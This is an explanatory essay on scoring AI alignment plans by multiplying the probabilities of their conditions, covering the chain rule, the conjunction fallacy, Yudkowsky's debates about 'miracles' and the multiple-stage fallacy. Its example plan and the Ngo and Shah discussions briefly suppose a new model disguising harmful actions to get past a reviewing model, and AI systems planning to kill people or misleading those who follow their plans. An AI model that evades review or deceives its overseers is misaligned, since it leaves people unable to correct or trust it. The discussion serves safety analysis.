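# Multiplying assumption probabilities and the multiple-stage fallacy in judging alignment plans

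## How a plan's chance of success is computed from its conditions

An alignment plan is a proposal for making advanced AI systems safe, either by getting them to do what people intend or by limiting the damage when they do not. Like any plan, it works only if certain conditions hold. An assumption is a condition that the planner accepts without proof. Alignment plans rely on unusually many assumptions because many of their conditions concern systems that nobody has built yet. Tests on present models give some evidence about future ones, but nobody can test a future model before it exists.

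One way to judge an alignment plan is to list the conditions for its success, give each a probability, and multiply the probabilities. The result is the plan's product score. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much to trust this score.

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, contains an alignment claim with unverified conditions. Yudkowsky wanted a more specific claim than the bare belief that an artificial general intelligence (a system with roughly human breadth of ability) would not want to kill anyone. He granted that some settings of a neural network would lead it to work out how to kill its programmers, but his draft claim rules these out through two conditions. The first is that gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts the network's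 settings in small steps to reduce a measured error, will reach only a certain region of the possible settings. The second is that no settings in that region are of the dangerous sort. Yudkowsky used letters as placeholders for the region and its properties, and he conceded that the statement was still too coarse.

A homelier plan will do for the arithmetic. Suppose a company trains a powerful new model and has an older model, which it trusts, review each action before it takes effect. For this to prevent serious harm, five things might have to be true:

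1. The older model recognises a harmful action when it sees one undisguised.
2. The new model cannot disguise harmful actions well enough to get them past review.
3. Every action that matters goes through the review.
4. Staff act on the warnings.
5. The company keeps the arrangement going when it slows the product down.

If each of these five conditions has an 80% chance of holding, and we multiply the probabilities as if the conditions were independent, the plan's chance of success is 0.8^5, or 33%. The plan is then more likely to fail than to work, even though each condition seemed fairly likely to hold. With ten such conditions, the chance would be 11%.

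### Degrees of belief, independence and the chain rule

The 80% is a degree of belief, or credence, rather than a frequency, because nobody can try the plan a hundred times and count the successes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. One way to interpret that number is that the person considers $80 an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if the thing is true.

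Betting also gives a reason why credences should obey the laws of probability. The encyclopedia's example is a person with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. That person would pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that pays $100 if it is false. The tickets cost $105 together and exactly one will pay out, so the person is certain to lose $5. Not everyone accepts that a practical loss proves anything about belief, but most philosophers in this tradition accept the conclusion. Someone who believes that a plan's five conditions are all necessary, that they are independent and that each is 80% likely cannot consistently believe that the plan will probably work, because the chance that all five hold is about 33%. Anyone who finds that absurdly low has to give up at least one of those three beliefs.

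Two conditions A and B are independent when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), which means that learning that one holds does not change the probability of the other. *Lecture 7 Independence and conditional probability*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with an invented population in which 40% of people have blond hair and 20% have blue eyes. If the two traits were independent, 40% × 20% = 8% of people would have both, but 10% do. Among blond people, the share with blue eyes is 10 out of 40, or 25%. This is the conditional probability of blue eyes given blond hair, written P(blue|blond), and multiplying it by the 40% who are blond gives the correct 10%.

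That correction, carried through a list of any length, is the chain rule. For three conditions:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The multiplication rule holds whether or not the conditions are independent, because each new factor is the probability of the next condition given that all the earlier ones hold. If the conditions are independent, this is the same as the probability of that condition on its own.

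Leaving out the supposition that the earlier conditions hold can cause a large error. In a worked example from Durham University's *Conditional probability and independence*, a player of a fantasy game meets a goblin with probability 3/8. A goblin carries a club with probability 1/4, and a goblin with a club wounds the player with probability 1/2. The chance of all three is 3/64, about 4.7%. If only goblins carry clubs, the overall chance of meeting a club is 3/32 and the overall chance of a wound is 3/64. Somebody who estimates each event without supposing the earlier ones and multiplies the three figures gets 0.16%, nearly thirty times too low. Each figure is correct, but the product counts the chance of meeting a goblin three times.

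The same thing can happen to the company's plan. Staff are more likely to act on warnings from a reviewer that is usually right, so the fourth condition is more likely to hold if the first does. If the first condition has a probability of 80% and each later one has a probability of 95% given those before it, the product is 65%, about double the original score. Every condition could still be 80% likely when taken alone. However, the probability that all five conditions hold can't exceed that of the least likely one, so the plan's chance of success can't be higher than 80%, no matter how the conditions depend on each other.

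Even if every pair of conditions is independent, multiplying all their probabilities can give the wrong answer. Durham's notes include an example with two fair coins and three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the coins match. Any two of these events are independent, but the first two together guarantee the third, so the chance of all three is 1/4, while multiplication gives 1/8. Full independence requires the product formula to hold for every group of two or more conditions. Five conditions require 26 equations, and it is hard to imagine anyone verifying them for a plan about future AI, so in practice people assume independence for convenience.

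### Stories that feel likelier than their parts

People usually multiply the probabilities because unaided judgment overestimates the chance that a series of steps will all succeed. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda to 142 undergraduates as an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of concern about social justice. Asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second. That answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. Experts did no better with forecasts. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, the psychologists asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic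 relations in 1983, and another group for the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. A plan also combines several events, and Tversky and Kahneman mention its successful execution as an outcome that people overrate when they judge by imagining a scenario.

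The strength of the conjunction effect depends a good deal on how the experiment is set up. In the 1983 study, only 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses made the error in one direct version of the Linda problem. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated a later experiment in the same line with 1,032 participants. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, describes the result as mixed because the effect appeared for Linda but not for a second character called James. Paying people for correct answers helps a little. A meta-analysis, *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), estimated that it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.40. Letting people consult one another seems to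 help more. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports experiments with mild incentives in which errors were well below the 1983 level and fell dramatically when participants could confer, particularly in groups of three. A research team discussing a plan is therefore probably less prone to the error than a student answering a questionnaire alone.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the forecasting errors arise because people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and the higher figure pulls up their estimate for the pair. On this account, people think of P(B|A) in the chain rule and do not lower it enough for the uncertainty about A. In one experiment that fits this explanation well, 58% of students said a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart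 attack. The share fell to 29% when the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age.

A causal link between steps inflates the intuitive estimate of a plan's chance of success. But when one step's success makes the next more likely, the steps are dependent, and multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low a number. The conjunction fallacy is a good reason to distrust a persuasive story about a plan, but it isn't evidence that the simple product is right.

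### The fewest assumptions

Computer security provides another reason to pay attention to the number of conditions, one that does not depend on how people misjudge stories. In the MIRI dialogue, a security professional called Coral contrasts "ordinary paranoia" with a security mindset. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the file of passwords, and so hides the file, or encrypts it and hides the key. Somebody with a security mindset dislikes having to assume that nobody will read the file. The better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check against what a user types but that does not reveal the password. A thief who reads the file still has nothing the system will accept, so the design no longer relies on the assumption that nobody will read it.

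Coral advises thinking of a system's security as resting on a story about why the system is safe, and building that story on "as few assumptions as possible". *Security Mindset*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong last edited by Abram Demski in 2022, condenses this advice into three requirements: the argument should have few assumptions, since each is "an additional chance to be wrong"; each assumption should be very certain on its own; and the conclusion should be a meaningful guarantee. The requirement that each assumption be very certain is the LessWrong page's wording, though it fits the spirit of the dialogue.

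Coral insists on such certainty because failures in these systems do not arrive at random. A program that takes a kilobyte of input can receive about 10^2400 different inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, random inputs would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program may find one. Coral adds that hostility matters less than the fact that some process is selecting for the rare bad case. A planner who gives a condition 99.9% because failures are rare in ordinary use may therefore have the wrong probability for a setting where some process is searching for them.

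Outside the dialogue, Yudkowsky applies this to AI. He had once discussed measuring how fast an AI system was improving itself, in case of a breakthrough overnight, and the other person replied that such rapid improvement seemed unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess. The system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it, so that the speed no longer matters. This removes a factor from the product, so there is no need to argue about its size. Dropping one of the company's five conditions would raise its score from 33% to 41%. However, removing a condition usually adds another. Here, as Yudkowsky grants, the suspension mechanism has to work. The score rises only if the new condition is more likely to hold than the one it replaces.

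The dialogue itself warns against taking the slogan literally: "it's better to use two true assumptions than one false assumption". In terms of probabilities, a plan that depends on two independent conditions, each more than about 89.4% likely (the square root of 0.8), has a better chance of success than a plan that depends on one condition that is 80% likely.

### What a bare count leaves out

Objecting that a plan "has too many assumptions" implicitly treats its conditions as independent and equally probable. If every condition has the same probability p, between 0 and 1, a plan with n conditions has a score of p^n, which shrinks as n grows. Ranking plans by their number of assumptions then gives the same order as ranking them by score. When the probabilities differ, the order can flip. A plan with one condition at 60% has fewer assumptions than a plan with three independent conditions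 at 95% each, but it scores 60% and the other plan scores 86%.

The number of assumptions also depends on how finely someone divides them. Coral asks Amber, the philanthropist in the dialogue, to replace "nobody can guess the password" with neutral facts, and the single belief becomes two. The first is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as hard to guess as 50 coin tosses), and the second is that no attacker can make more than a trillion tries. The limit on tries then splits into three more beliefs, that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that an attack lasts less than a month, and that the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Multiplied together, these limits allow somewhat under a trillion tries. One assumption has become four, but the login system is as secure as before. The longer list is, if anything, more useful, because a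 person can check each item.

Listing a plan's conditions is useful even to someone who never multiplies their probabilities. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral defends business plans, nearly all of which turn out wrong, because they put current beliefs about key assumptions in writing and help people decide which to test first. Multiplying the probabilities also gives a rough guide to where improvement would matter most. If the other factors stay fixed, raising a condition's probability from 50% to 60% multiplies the plan's score by 1.2, while raising one from 80% to 90% multiplies it by 1.125.

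The score is a sound verdict on the plan only if the plan needs every condition on the list, each probability is conditional on the earlier ones, and the numbers are accurate. If an automatic brake would stop the new model even when staff ignored a warning, the fourth condition would not be necessary and its 80% should not be in the product. The conditions may also depend on each other. A company that takes warnings seriously is likely to keep paying for the review, and the dialogue has a similar case in which a single flaw may expose seven hidden keys together. Small errors in the numbers also compound. If the five probabilities had been 90% instead of 80%, the product would have been 59% instead of 33%. A modest error repeated at every step is part of what Yudkowsky, despite his own advice about assumptions, has attacked as the multiple-stage fallacy.

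## The claim that a plan needs several miracles

The company's plan scored low because it had five conditions, though each was fairly likely. Critics of alignment plans often make a harsher complaint, that a plan needs a miracle, or several. A miracle here is a condition that the plan needs but that the speaker thinks is very unlikely on its own. Yudkowsky used the word repeatedly in late 2021, in written conversations that MIRI set up between him and other AI researchers.

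### An AI that only designs nanosystems

The first of these conversations was with Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few groups would have artificial general intelligence for the first three months to two years. After that, too many others would be able to build a version that destroys the world. Before then, somebody would have to use the technology for what he calls a pivotal act, one powerful enough to prevent this. His usual example was to build self-replicating nanosystems, machines on the scale of molecules, that melt all the world's GPUs (the chips that run AI). He chose it to show how much power a pivotal act takes, and said he did not plan to do it.

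An AI that could do this could also kill everyone. Yudkowsky hoped that, in the unlikely cases where humanity survives, it could manage with a superintelligence that only engineered nanosystems and avoided more dangerous subjects. When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed on 8 September 2021, Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differs from predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could already do safely. Yudkowsky described an AI that memorises vast numbers of shallow patterns and combines them to become skilled at nanoengineering. It never learns generally enough to notice the humans around it, but still understands the goal they have given it. He called this "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get".

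He did not expect it to happen. A system trained only to drive red cars, he said, will be very close to one that can drive blue cars, and he thought that skill at nanoengineering would similarly bring other abilities with it. He also warned that people whose model implies they are going to die do not get to start believing in particular miracles, and should stay open to any miracle, including one nobody has thought of. The claim that something will surprise us in a helpful way is true if any one of many surprises occurs, so it is more likely than any single surprise a planner could name beforehand.

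When Ngo summarized him as claiming that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that his forecast of disaster applied only if people carried on roughly as they were. In that case, he wrote, humanity was "well over an order of magnitude away from surviving, unless a miracle occurs".

Calling an event a miracle requires a model that predicts it will not happen, and Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky's model was firm enough. Much of Yudkowsky's pessimism rests on an abstraction he calls consequentialism, roughly a system's ability to find actions that lead to a given outcome. Ngo had asked what this abstraction had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky replied that the question suited a theory like Newton's gravity, which led to the discovery of Neptune, but not a tool like calculus or probability theory. With a tool, one should ask how we know that the real thing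 resembles the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense. When Yudkowsky told him that something followed from consequentialism, he felt much as he would if George Soros told him that something followed from Soros's theory of reflexivity. The way calculus applies to mechanics is clear enough to prevent such confusion.

Yudkowsky had conceded some surprises. AI capabilities had grown a great deal without the self-improvement he stressed in a 2008 debate, and he allowed that he might have missed something. If reality departs from a model fairly often, "miracle" is too strong a word for the next departure. He replied in 2022 that being wrong seldom helps. When an engineer has a mistaken theory of rockets, the rocket explodes even earlier than expected rather than reaching its target on half the fuel. The comparison works if a safe outcome is as narrow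 a target as a successful launch, but he and Ngo disagreed partly about that. Ngo was unsure how hard alignment would be, and thought that on some important points the last decade's evidence suggested it would be easier.

### Whether a useful assistant would already be dangerous

On 6 November 2021 Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, sent Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their debate for the *Alignment Newsletter*. MIRI published the resulting emails and chat as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). In the draft, Shah described Ngo as suggesting that people might save the world with narrow AI systems, such as ones that do better alignment research, and Yudkowsky as replying that this was plausible but unlikely.

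Yudkowsky rejected the word "plausible". He wrote that an AI that does alignment research better than people is dangerous because the work itself is so powerful, whatever method the AI uses. Wanting a system weak enough to be safe and strong enough to save the world, he said, was almost always "a case of asking for nonwet water". Shah then proposed saying instead that an AI able to help with alignment research enough to matter is almost certainly dangerous already. He explained that he had taken "plausible" from Yudkowsky's remark about miracles. But that remark was about an AI that designs nanosystems, and Yudkowsky had told Ngo at the outset that solving alignment was more dangerous than designing nanosystems, because it seemed to require writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail.

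Shah's rewording amounts to the claim that an AI might well be useful for alignment research, and one might well be safe, but the conditional probability P(safe|useful enough) is close to zero. If that is right, a plan that needs both properties in one system needs a miracle, even if each looks easy to get separately.

Yudkowsky suspected that the idea of a narrow AI assistant sounds hopeful only because people leave it vague, picturing a powerful system when asked whether it is useful and a weak one when asked whether it is safe. He asked what a safely narrow AI would do. Shah suggested that an assistant could inspect a neural network and label its parts in terms people understand, or even rewrite the network as readable code. It could also search for inputs that make another AI behave badly, which developers could then use for training or testing.

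Yudkowsky answered that "AIs helping us with alignment" can mean three things. An extremely intelligent system might provide the methods for building a robust superintelligence, which would be enough to save the world, but he thought a system that intelligent would kill everyone. An AI might help with literature reviews, which is safe but far too weak. He said that if literature reviews could prevent extinction, people should already be spending at least $50 million on them. Or researchers might use clever training methods to get translations of what goes on inside a network. He had always expected people to try this but expected it to fall short, because better translations would give stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill people without giving anyone a way to change its plans.

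Shah said he meant the translations, and that this had turned out not to be the crux of their disagreement. He expected AI systems to move gradually from shallow rules of thumb to the far-reaching planning that worries Yudkowsky, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If the change is gradual, precautions can help without solving the whole problem. For example, an AI that only writes plans for people to carry out has to be more intelligent before it can cause extinction, because its plans must be complicated enough to mislead the people following them. Shah thought there was a real chance that such precautions would keep working up to the level of intelligence a pivotal act requires.

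The two also disagreed about what happens when an AI trained to behave well on harmless tasks moves on to powerful ones. Yudkowsky expected its competence to carry over and its willingness to accept correction to fail. Shah saw no particular reason to expect safety, but no great reason to expect disaster either. Someone with Shah's view might give the condition a probability of 30% or 50%, and would not call it a miracle.

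*Possible miracles*, by Akash and Thomas, lists 19 ways in which things might turn out well. One is that there is a "goldilocks zone" in which a model is strong enough to help and weak enough to align. Akash, who wrote the first draft, included it even though he found the argument that no such zone exists plausible and even likely.

### Three conditions at 5%

Suppose a plan needs three miracles, here meaning conditions that each have a 5% chance of holding. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. The chance would be higher if the conditions tended to hold together.

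The figure can also be expressed in bits, where one bit is the luck needed for a coin to land heads. The base-2 logarithm of 8,000 is about 13, so the plan needs as much luck as 13 heads in a row. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding bits. Each 5% condition adds about 4.3 bits, while a condition with an 80% chance adds only about 0.32. One miracle therefore lowers a plan's score about as much as 13 of the ordinary conditions in the company's plan.

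This arithmetic applies only when the plan needs every one of the conditions. Yudkowsky mentioned 5% to Shah as the usual share of ideas that work. He said he had plenty of ideas for making neural networks more transparent, and that if somebody could test 60 of them, as many as three might succeed. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If a plan instead needs three particular independent things to go right, each with a 5% chance, the probability that all three do is 1 in 8,000. Yudkowsky remained pessimistic because transparency would meet only one of the conditions for survival, and people would still need a way to fix what they saw.

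The 5% is also open to challenge. Akash worried that the word "miracle" implies a chance of success below 1% and encourages people to wait and hope instead of making things happen. He kept it because "Reasons for Hope" struck the wrong tone. Some of the entries are hardly miraculous, such as the possibility that existing safety methods will be enough. He admitted that calling these miracles would seem odd to anyone who wasn't very pessimistic.

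One reply is that Yudkowsky uses "miracle" to mean a surprise. In another discussion from November 2021, he spoke of hoping for "a miracle that violates some aspect of my background model". A colleague at MIRI who later quoted the remark explained that "miracle" there meant a surprising and welcome failure of the model, rather than an event of negligible probability. On that definition, a miracle might have a 20% chance. Three independent miracles at 20% each have a joint probability of 1 in 125, which is 64 times the probability of three at 5% each. The claim that a plan needs three miracles therefore doesn't establish how unlikely the plan is to succeed unless the critic also estimates the probability of each one.

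A list of possible miracles does not show that a plan needs all of them. If each of the 19 entries had an independent 5% chance and any one were enough, the chance of at least one would be about 62%. Akash and Thomas give no such figures, and many of their entries would not be enough alone. For example, a slowdown in computing power would give people more time, but they would still have to use it well.

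### Assuming the improbable thing is true

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". The announcement was partly a joke, but he was serious in thinking that humanity would almost certainly fail to survive advanced AI. He urged people to improve the odds anyway, without deceiving themselves about them. An imaginary questioner in the post wants to act as though their clever scheme for saving the world will work, because everyone is dead if it doesn't, and Yudkowsky tells them not to.

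The questioner's reasoning is sound in one special case, when all the projects being compared depend on the same assumption. Suppose that project X gives humanity a 40% chance of survival if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false, and that the assumption has a 5% chance of being true. X is then worth 2 percentage points of survival. Project Y adds 3 points if the assumption is true and nothing if it is false, so it is worth 0.15 points. A researcher choosing between them can take the assumption for granted, because neither project achieves anything if it is false. Doing so multiplies both values by 20 and leaves X ahead.

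Now suppose Y adds its 3 points whether or not the assumption is true. Y is then the better project, by 3 points to 2, but a researcher who takes the assumption for granted will compare 40 points with 3 and choose X.

One improbable assumption may therefore be tolerable, either because every worthwhile project shares it or because X is still worthwhile after the correction. Further assumptions quickly make X harder to justify. If X needs three independent assumptions at 5% each, it is worth 0.005 percentage points, and a researcher who takes all three for granted overrates it by a factor of 8,000. With more assumptions, it is also harder to believe that nothing else would help if any of them were false.

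Yudkowsky's main worry was that people do not stop at one improbable assumption. They meet an unwelcome fact, decide they may as well assume it is false because they are doomed otherwise, and do the same with the next, usually without keeping count. If there were a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, he wrote, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever". He also thought that humanity survives mostly in worlds where people faced their poor chances and worked to improve them, and so were ready when unexpected luck came. Resources spent on a desperate scheme are not available for that work.

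He also believed that people's estimates for such schemes are far too high to begin with. If a scheme seemed certain to work even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice. He wrote that if something in an untested and complicated field seems 40% likely to work, its real chance is 0%. He can't have meant the zero literally, but with a discount anywhere near this large, many conditions that planners consider merely doubtful would count as miracles.

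### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted most of this but objected to the mood. A losing player in the card game Magic: The Gathering looks for "outs", the draws that could still win the game, and plays as though one of them will come. Ladish thought this framing described the same strategy as Yudkowsky's but was much better for morale. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure had hurt their motivation.

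The advice sounds much like assuming something improbable, and Ladish tried to distinguish the two. He too opposed betting on a particular unlikely scheme because it was comforting. But he thought any workable plan would probably need several things to go right, and that a person could reasonably work on one of them while doubting that the others would happen in time.

Yudkowsky's own measure of progress supports this. He counted "dignity" in bits of the log odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds earns one bit. Raising one of three 5% conditions to 10% doubles the plan's score from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 4,000, which earns one bit without anyone having to pretend that the other two conditions hold. But a bit adds very little to the chance of survival when the odds are this low. Going from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 4,000 adds about 0.0125 percentage points, while going from even odds to two to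 one adds about 17 points. Yudkowsky said that he had worked hardest when survival seemed roughly 50% likely, because effort counted for more then.

Several commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* thought the card game Magic was a poor guide, because a player can work out which cards, or "outs", would save the game, and nobody has such a list for AI. Someone who plays only to the outs they can think of may ruin others they never noticed. One commenter feared that a few readers would conclude only a drastic plan was left, and pointed out that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Another recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can assume a convenient world "approximately once" before it becomes a bad idea.

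Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find and said that people who have none should spend their time looking. That could mean searching for new alignment strategies, recruiting talented researchers, or finding policies that would slow the race to build AI. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research. Ladish told the commenters that he did not know of any outs either, but thought he knew some things an out might require and was working on those.

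## The multiple-stage fallacy and the forecast behind it

Yudkowsky's warning against stacking improbable assumptions relies on multiplying their probabilities. But in a 2016 post, he had criticized multiplying probabilities along a list of stages (conditions that must hold one after another). He called the error the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example was a forecast about Donald Trump.

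### Six stages at 50%

In August 2015 Nate Silver, editor of the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky contributed to, recounts the forecast. Silver thought Trump had to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 0.5^6, or 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at about 2%.

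Trump won the nomination, but that alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong. A forecaster who makes hundreds of sound forecasts at 2% will see several of them come true. The result favours people who gave a higher probability, since someone who said 12% thought it six times as likely as Silver did. But it is one result, and Yudkowsky chose the example when the forecast was already going badly.

Checking the forecast halfway gave him a better argument than the outcome did. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver had put the remaining two at 50% each, so Trump's chance should then have been 25%. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, put it at 75%. Arbital says a low number may have been reasonable in August, but criticizes Silver for also committing himself to the view that Trump would probably still lose if he got that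 far, when people who had watched him get there thought he would probably win.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Silver. The market odds reflected not only that Trump had passed four stages, but also how big his victories were and which rivals had dropped out. Silver's 25% had to cover every way of reaching the fifth stage, including narrowly. Some of the gap may come from information that nobody could have had in August, but the difference between 25% and 75% is still large.

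The halfway check also doesn't establish what the original total should have been. If the last two stages should have had a combined probability of 75% and the first four keep their 50% each, the product rises from 1.6% to 4.7%. But a forecaster could accept the 75% and still defend a total of 2% by giving each of the first four stages about 40%. The check shows that Silver put too much of his doubt in the late stages, but not whether he had too much doubt overall.

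*We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion thread on MetaFilter, quotes Silver's post-mortem from that May, in which he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Correcting only the last two stages does not raise the forecast that far. Even with a 75% chance of passing both, the first four stages would have needed about 60% to 67% each, which is a modest change. Six stages at 70% multiply to 12%, while six at 50% multiply to about 1.6%, so a forecaster who is 20 points too low at every stage ends up with a total more than seven times too small.

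Silver explained his error by saying that he had acted like a pundit. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed that Silver had built no real statistical model, and thought that clear signs had pointed towards Trump for a long time. On this account, the problem was that the 50% figures were guesses that paid too little attention to the data, and a single overall guess made the same way might have been just as bad. Yudkowsky's theory goes further and tries to explain why breaking a forecast into stages leads even a skilled forecaster to guess too low.

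### Yudkowsky's three errors

Arbital defines the multiple-stage fallacy as listing several stages on the way to an outcome, assigning each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. The alleged problem is that anyone who tries hard enough can do this to almost any proposition, including ones that turn out to be true. Yudkowsky attributed the small numbers to three errors.

His first point was that each stage's probability must be conditional on all the earlier stages having succeeded, as the chain rule requires. He suspected that Silver had instead pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. According to Morris (2016), Silver and his team had compared Trump to earlier flimsy candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann. A candidate like that would struggle to collect delegates but would also be unlikely to survive the first four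 stages, so an estimate for the fifth should be based on the sort of candidate who would survive them.

Silver certainly knew about conditional probabilities, so Yudkowsky added a subtler version of the error. When people try to suppose that the earlier stages succeeded, they still change their minds too little, because imagining a surprise moves them less than seeing one. He wondered whether this was a sort of reverse hindsight bias (hindsight bias is the tendency to feel, after an event, that one had expected it). Silver's later numbers are consistent with this. Morris reports that in early January 2016 Silver still gave Trump only a 12% or 13% chance. No state had voted by then, so Trump had passed at most two stages, and the August figures would have given him 6% or less. Silver's new estimate was roughly double that, though other news may also have moved him.

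The next error is to ignore alternative routes. If there is more than one way to reach a later stage, the outcome does not require every stage on the list. In the original post, as quoted in the blogger Jeff Kaufman's reply *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky said this error didn't seem to have played a critical role in Silver's forecast. Arbital's version, which covers later events, does give an example. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to survive the sixth. Leaving the sixth stage out of the product would have doubled the forecast to about 3%.

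The last error on Yudkowsky's list is in choosing the probabilities. He thought people drift towards middling values and avoid figures like 95%, a psychological claim that experiments can test. If he is right, the total depends on how many stages there are. Suppose a stage has a 50% chance and somebody splits it into two equally likely steps. Each step should get about 71%, which keeps the product at 50%. A person who gives each step 50% instead lowers the total to 25% without having learned anything new. Yudkowsky added that a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to list more stages, and can do so while letting the reader supply every number.

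The same reluctance can inflate a total when any one of many routes would be enough. In the comments on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, another post by Kaufman, one reader imagined people who never go above 99% for any step. They would give a process of 100 steps at most a 37% chance of success. If they also never go below 1%, they would have to accept at least a 63% chance of success when there are 100 independent routes to it.

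Arbital warns that the fallacy is particularly dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence. The markets' 75% for Trump's nomination must have meant something like an 80% chance that he would get enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would survive the convention if he did. Without a market price to cite, a forecaster who wrote down 90% would have been open to the objection that things people are 90% sure of happen less than 90% of the time. Readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may also find a small product more persuasive than they should.

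Yudkowsky advised giving up the method. He said he had never reasoned this way, and he called it "a doomed methodology" because even Silver could not make it work.

### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky cited *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011) as the worst case, calling it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. In it, Kaufman tried to decide whether to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Signing up cost about $300 a year. He thought he would pay at most $10,000 a year if revival were certain, so he would sign up if the chance of success was at least 1 in 33.

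He listed 31 ways cryonics could fail, from botched paperwork to a future in which nobody wants to revive him. In *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011), the version he posted on LessWrong a few days later, he put the chance of something going wrong at 86% for getting frozen, 80% for staying frozen, 93% for revival and 5% for anything else. Together these left a 1 in 567 chance of success.

With so many items, small errors can change the answer a great deal. Kaufman's figures give each of the 31 things an average chance of about 82% of going right. If that average had been a little over 89%, the product would have reached 1 in 33 and he would have signed up. So it mattered a good deal whether Yudkowsky's criticisms were correct.

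Kaufman answered them one by one. He agreed that people can mislead themselves and others by misusing the method, but denied that his post did so. He said he had used conditional probabilities, and a footnote in the 2011 post confirms that each figure assumes none of the earlier failures has happened. The figure for his cryonics company going out of business, for example, covers only cases where society has not collapsed. He suggested that Yudkowsky might have missed this because it was in a footnote.

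He conceded that it is hard to update far enough on imagined events. He had tried to allow for this, for example by giving only a 5% chance that simulating him would be too expensive, since a world that got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. But he called the difficulty "a real downside" of such models and a reason to take their predictions less seriously.

Kaufman had left out alternative routes because he saw none worth including. He expected a revived person to run as a computer simulation. He gave reviving the body itself less than a 0.1% chance, because the chemicals that protect tissue during freezing are toxic. He thought other suggestions were even less likely, such as people in other universes copying a frozen person into theirs. But a participant in the 2012 discussion of *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* recalled giving that idea a chance of around 1%.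 Kaufman's total was by then 1 in 1,500, so anyone who accepts the 1% should think copying is about 15 times as likely as the route he had analysed. When the product of the stages is this small, even a far-fetched alternative can add more to the overall chance of success than the route those stages describe.

Kaufman agreed that forecasters have to guard against middling numbers, and conceded that his first version had a problem of this kind. Four of its 31 items were "other", and together they gave a 74% chance of failure. Without them the answer would have been about 1 in 147, which is nearly four times better but still well short of 1 in 33. He said he had fixed this in a later version. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work, had set his threshold before building the model, and would have signed up if the answer had come out the other way.

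The later version, in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, is a small test of whether the list itself forces a low answer. Kaufman and five others each estimated the chances of 24 possible failures, only one of them "other". Their odds of success ranged from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,500, so the list did not push them all towards zero. Kelly, the most hopeful, put the overall chance of failure at 35%, which implies an average chance of more than 98% of each item going right. Kaufman noted that people were willing to give near-zero chances of failure where a problem seemed very unlikely, and that a few items accounted for most of each total. The six estimates were not independent, since the participants shared their answers aloud as they went, and one of them thought that five had anchored on each other.

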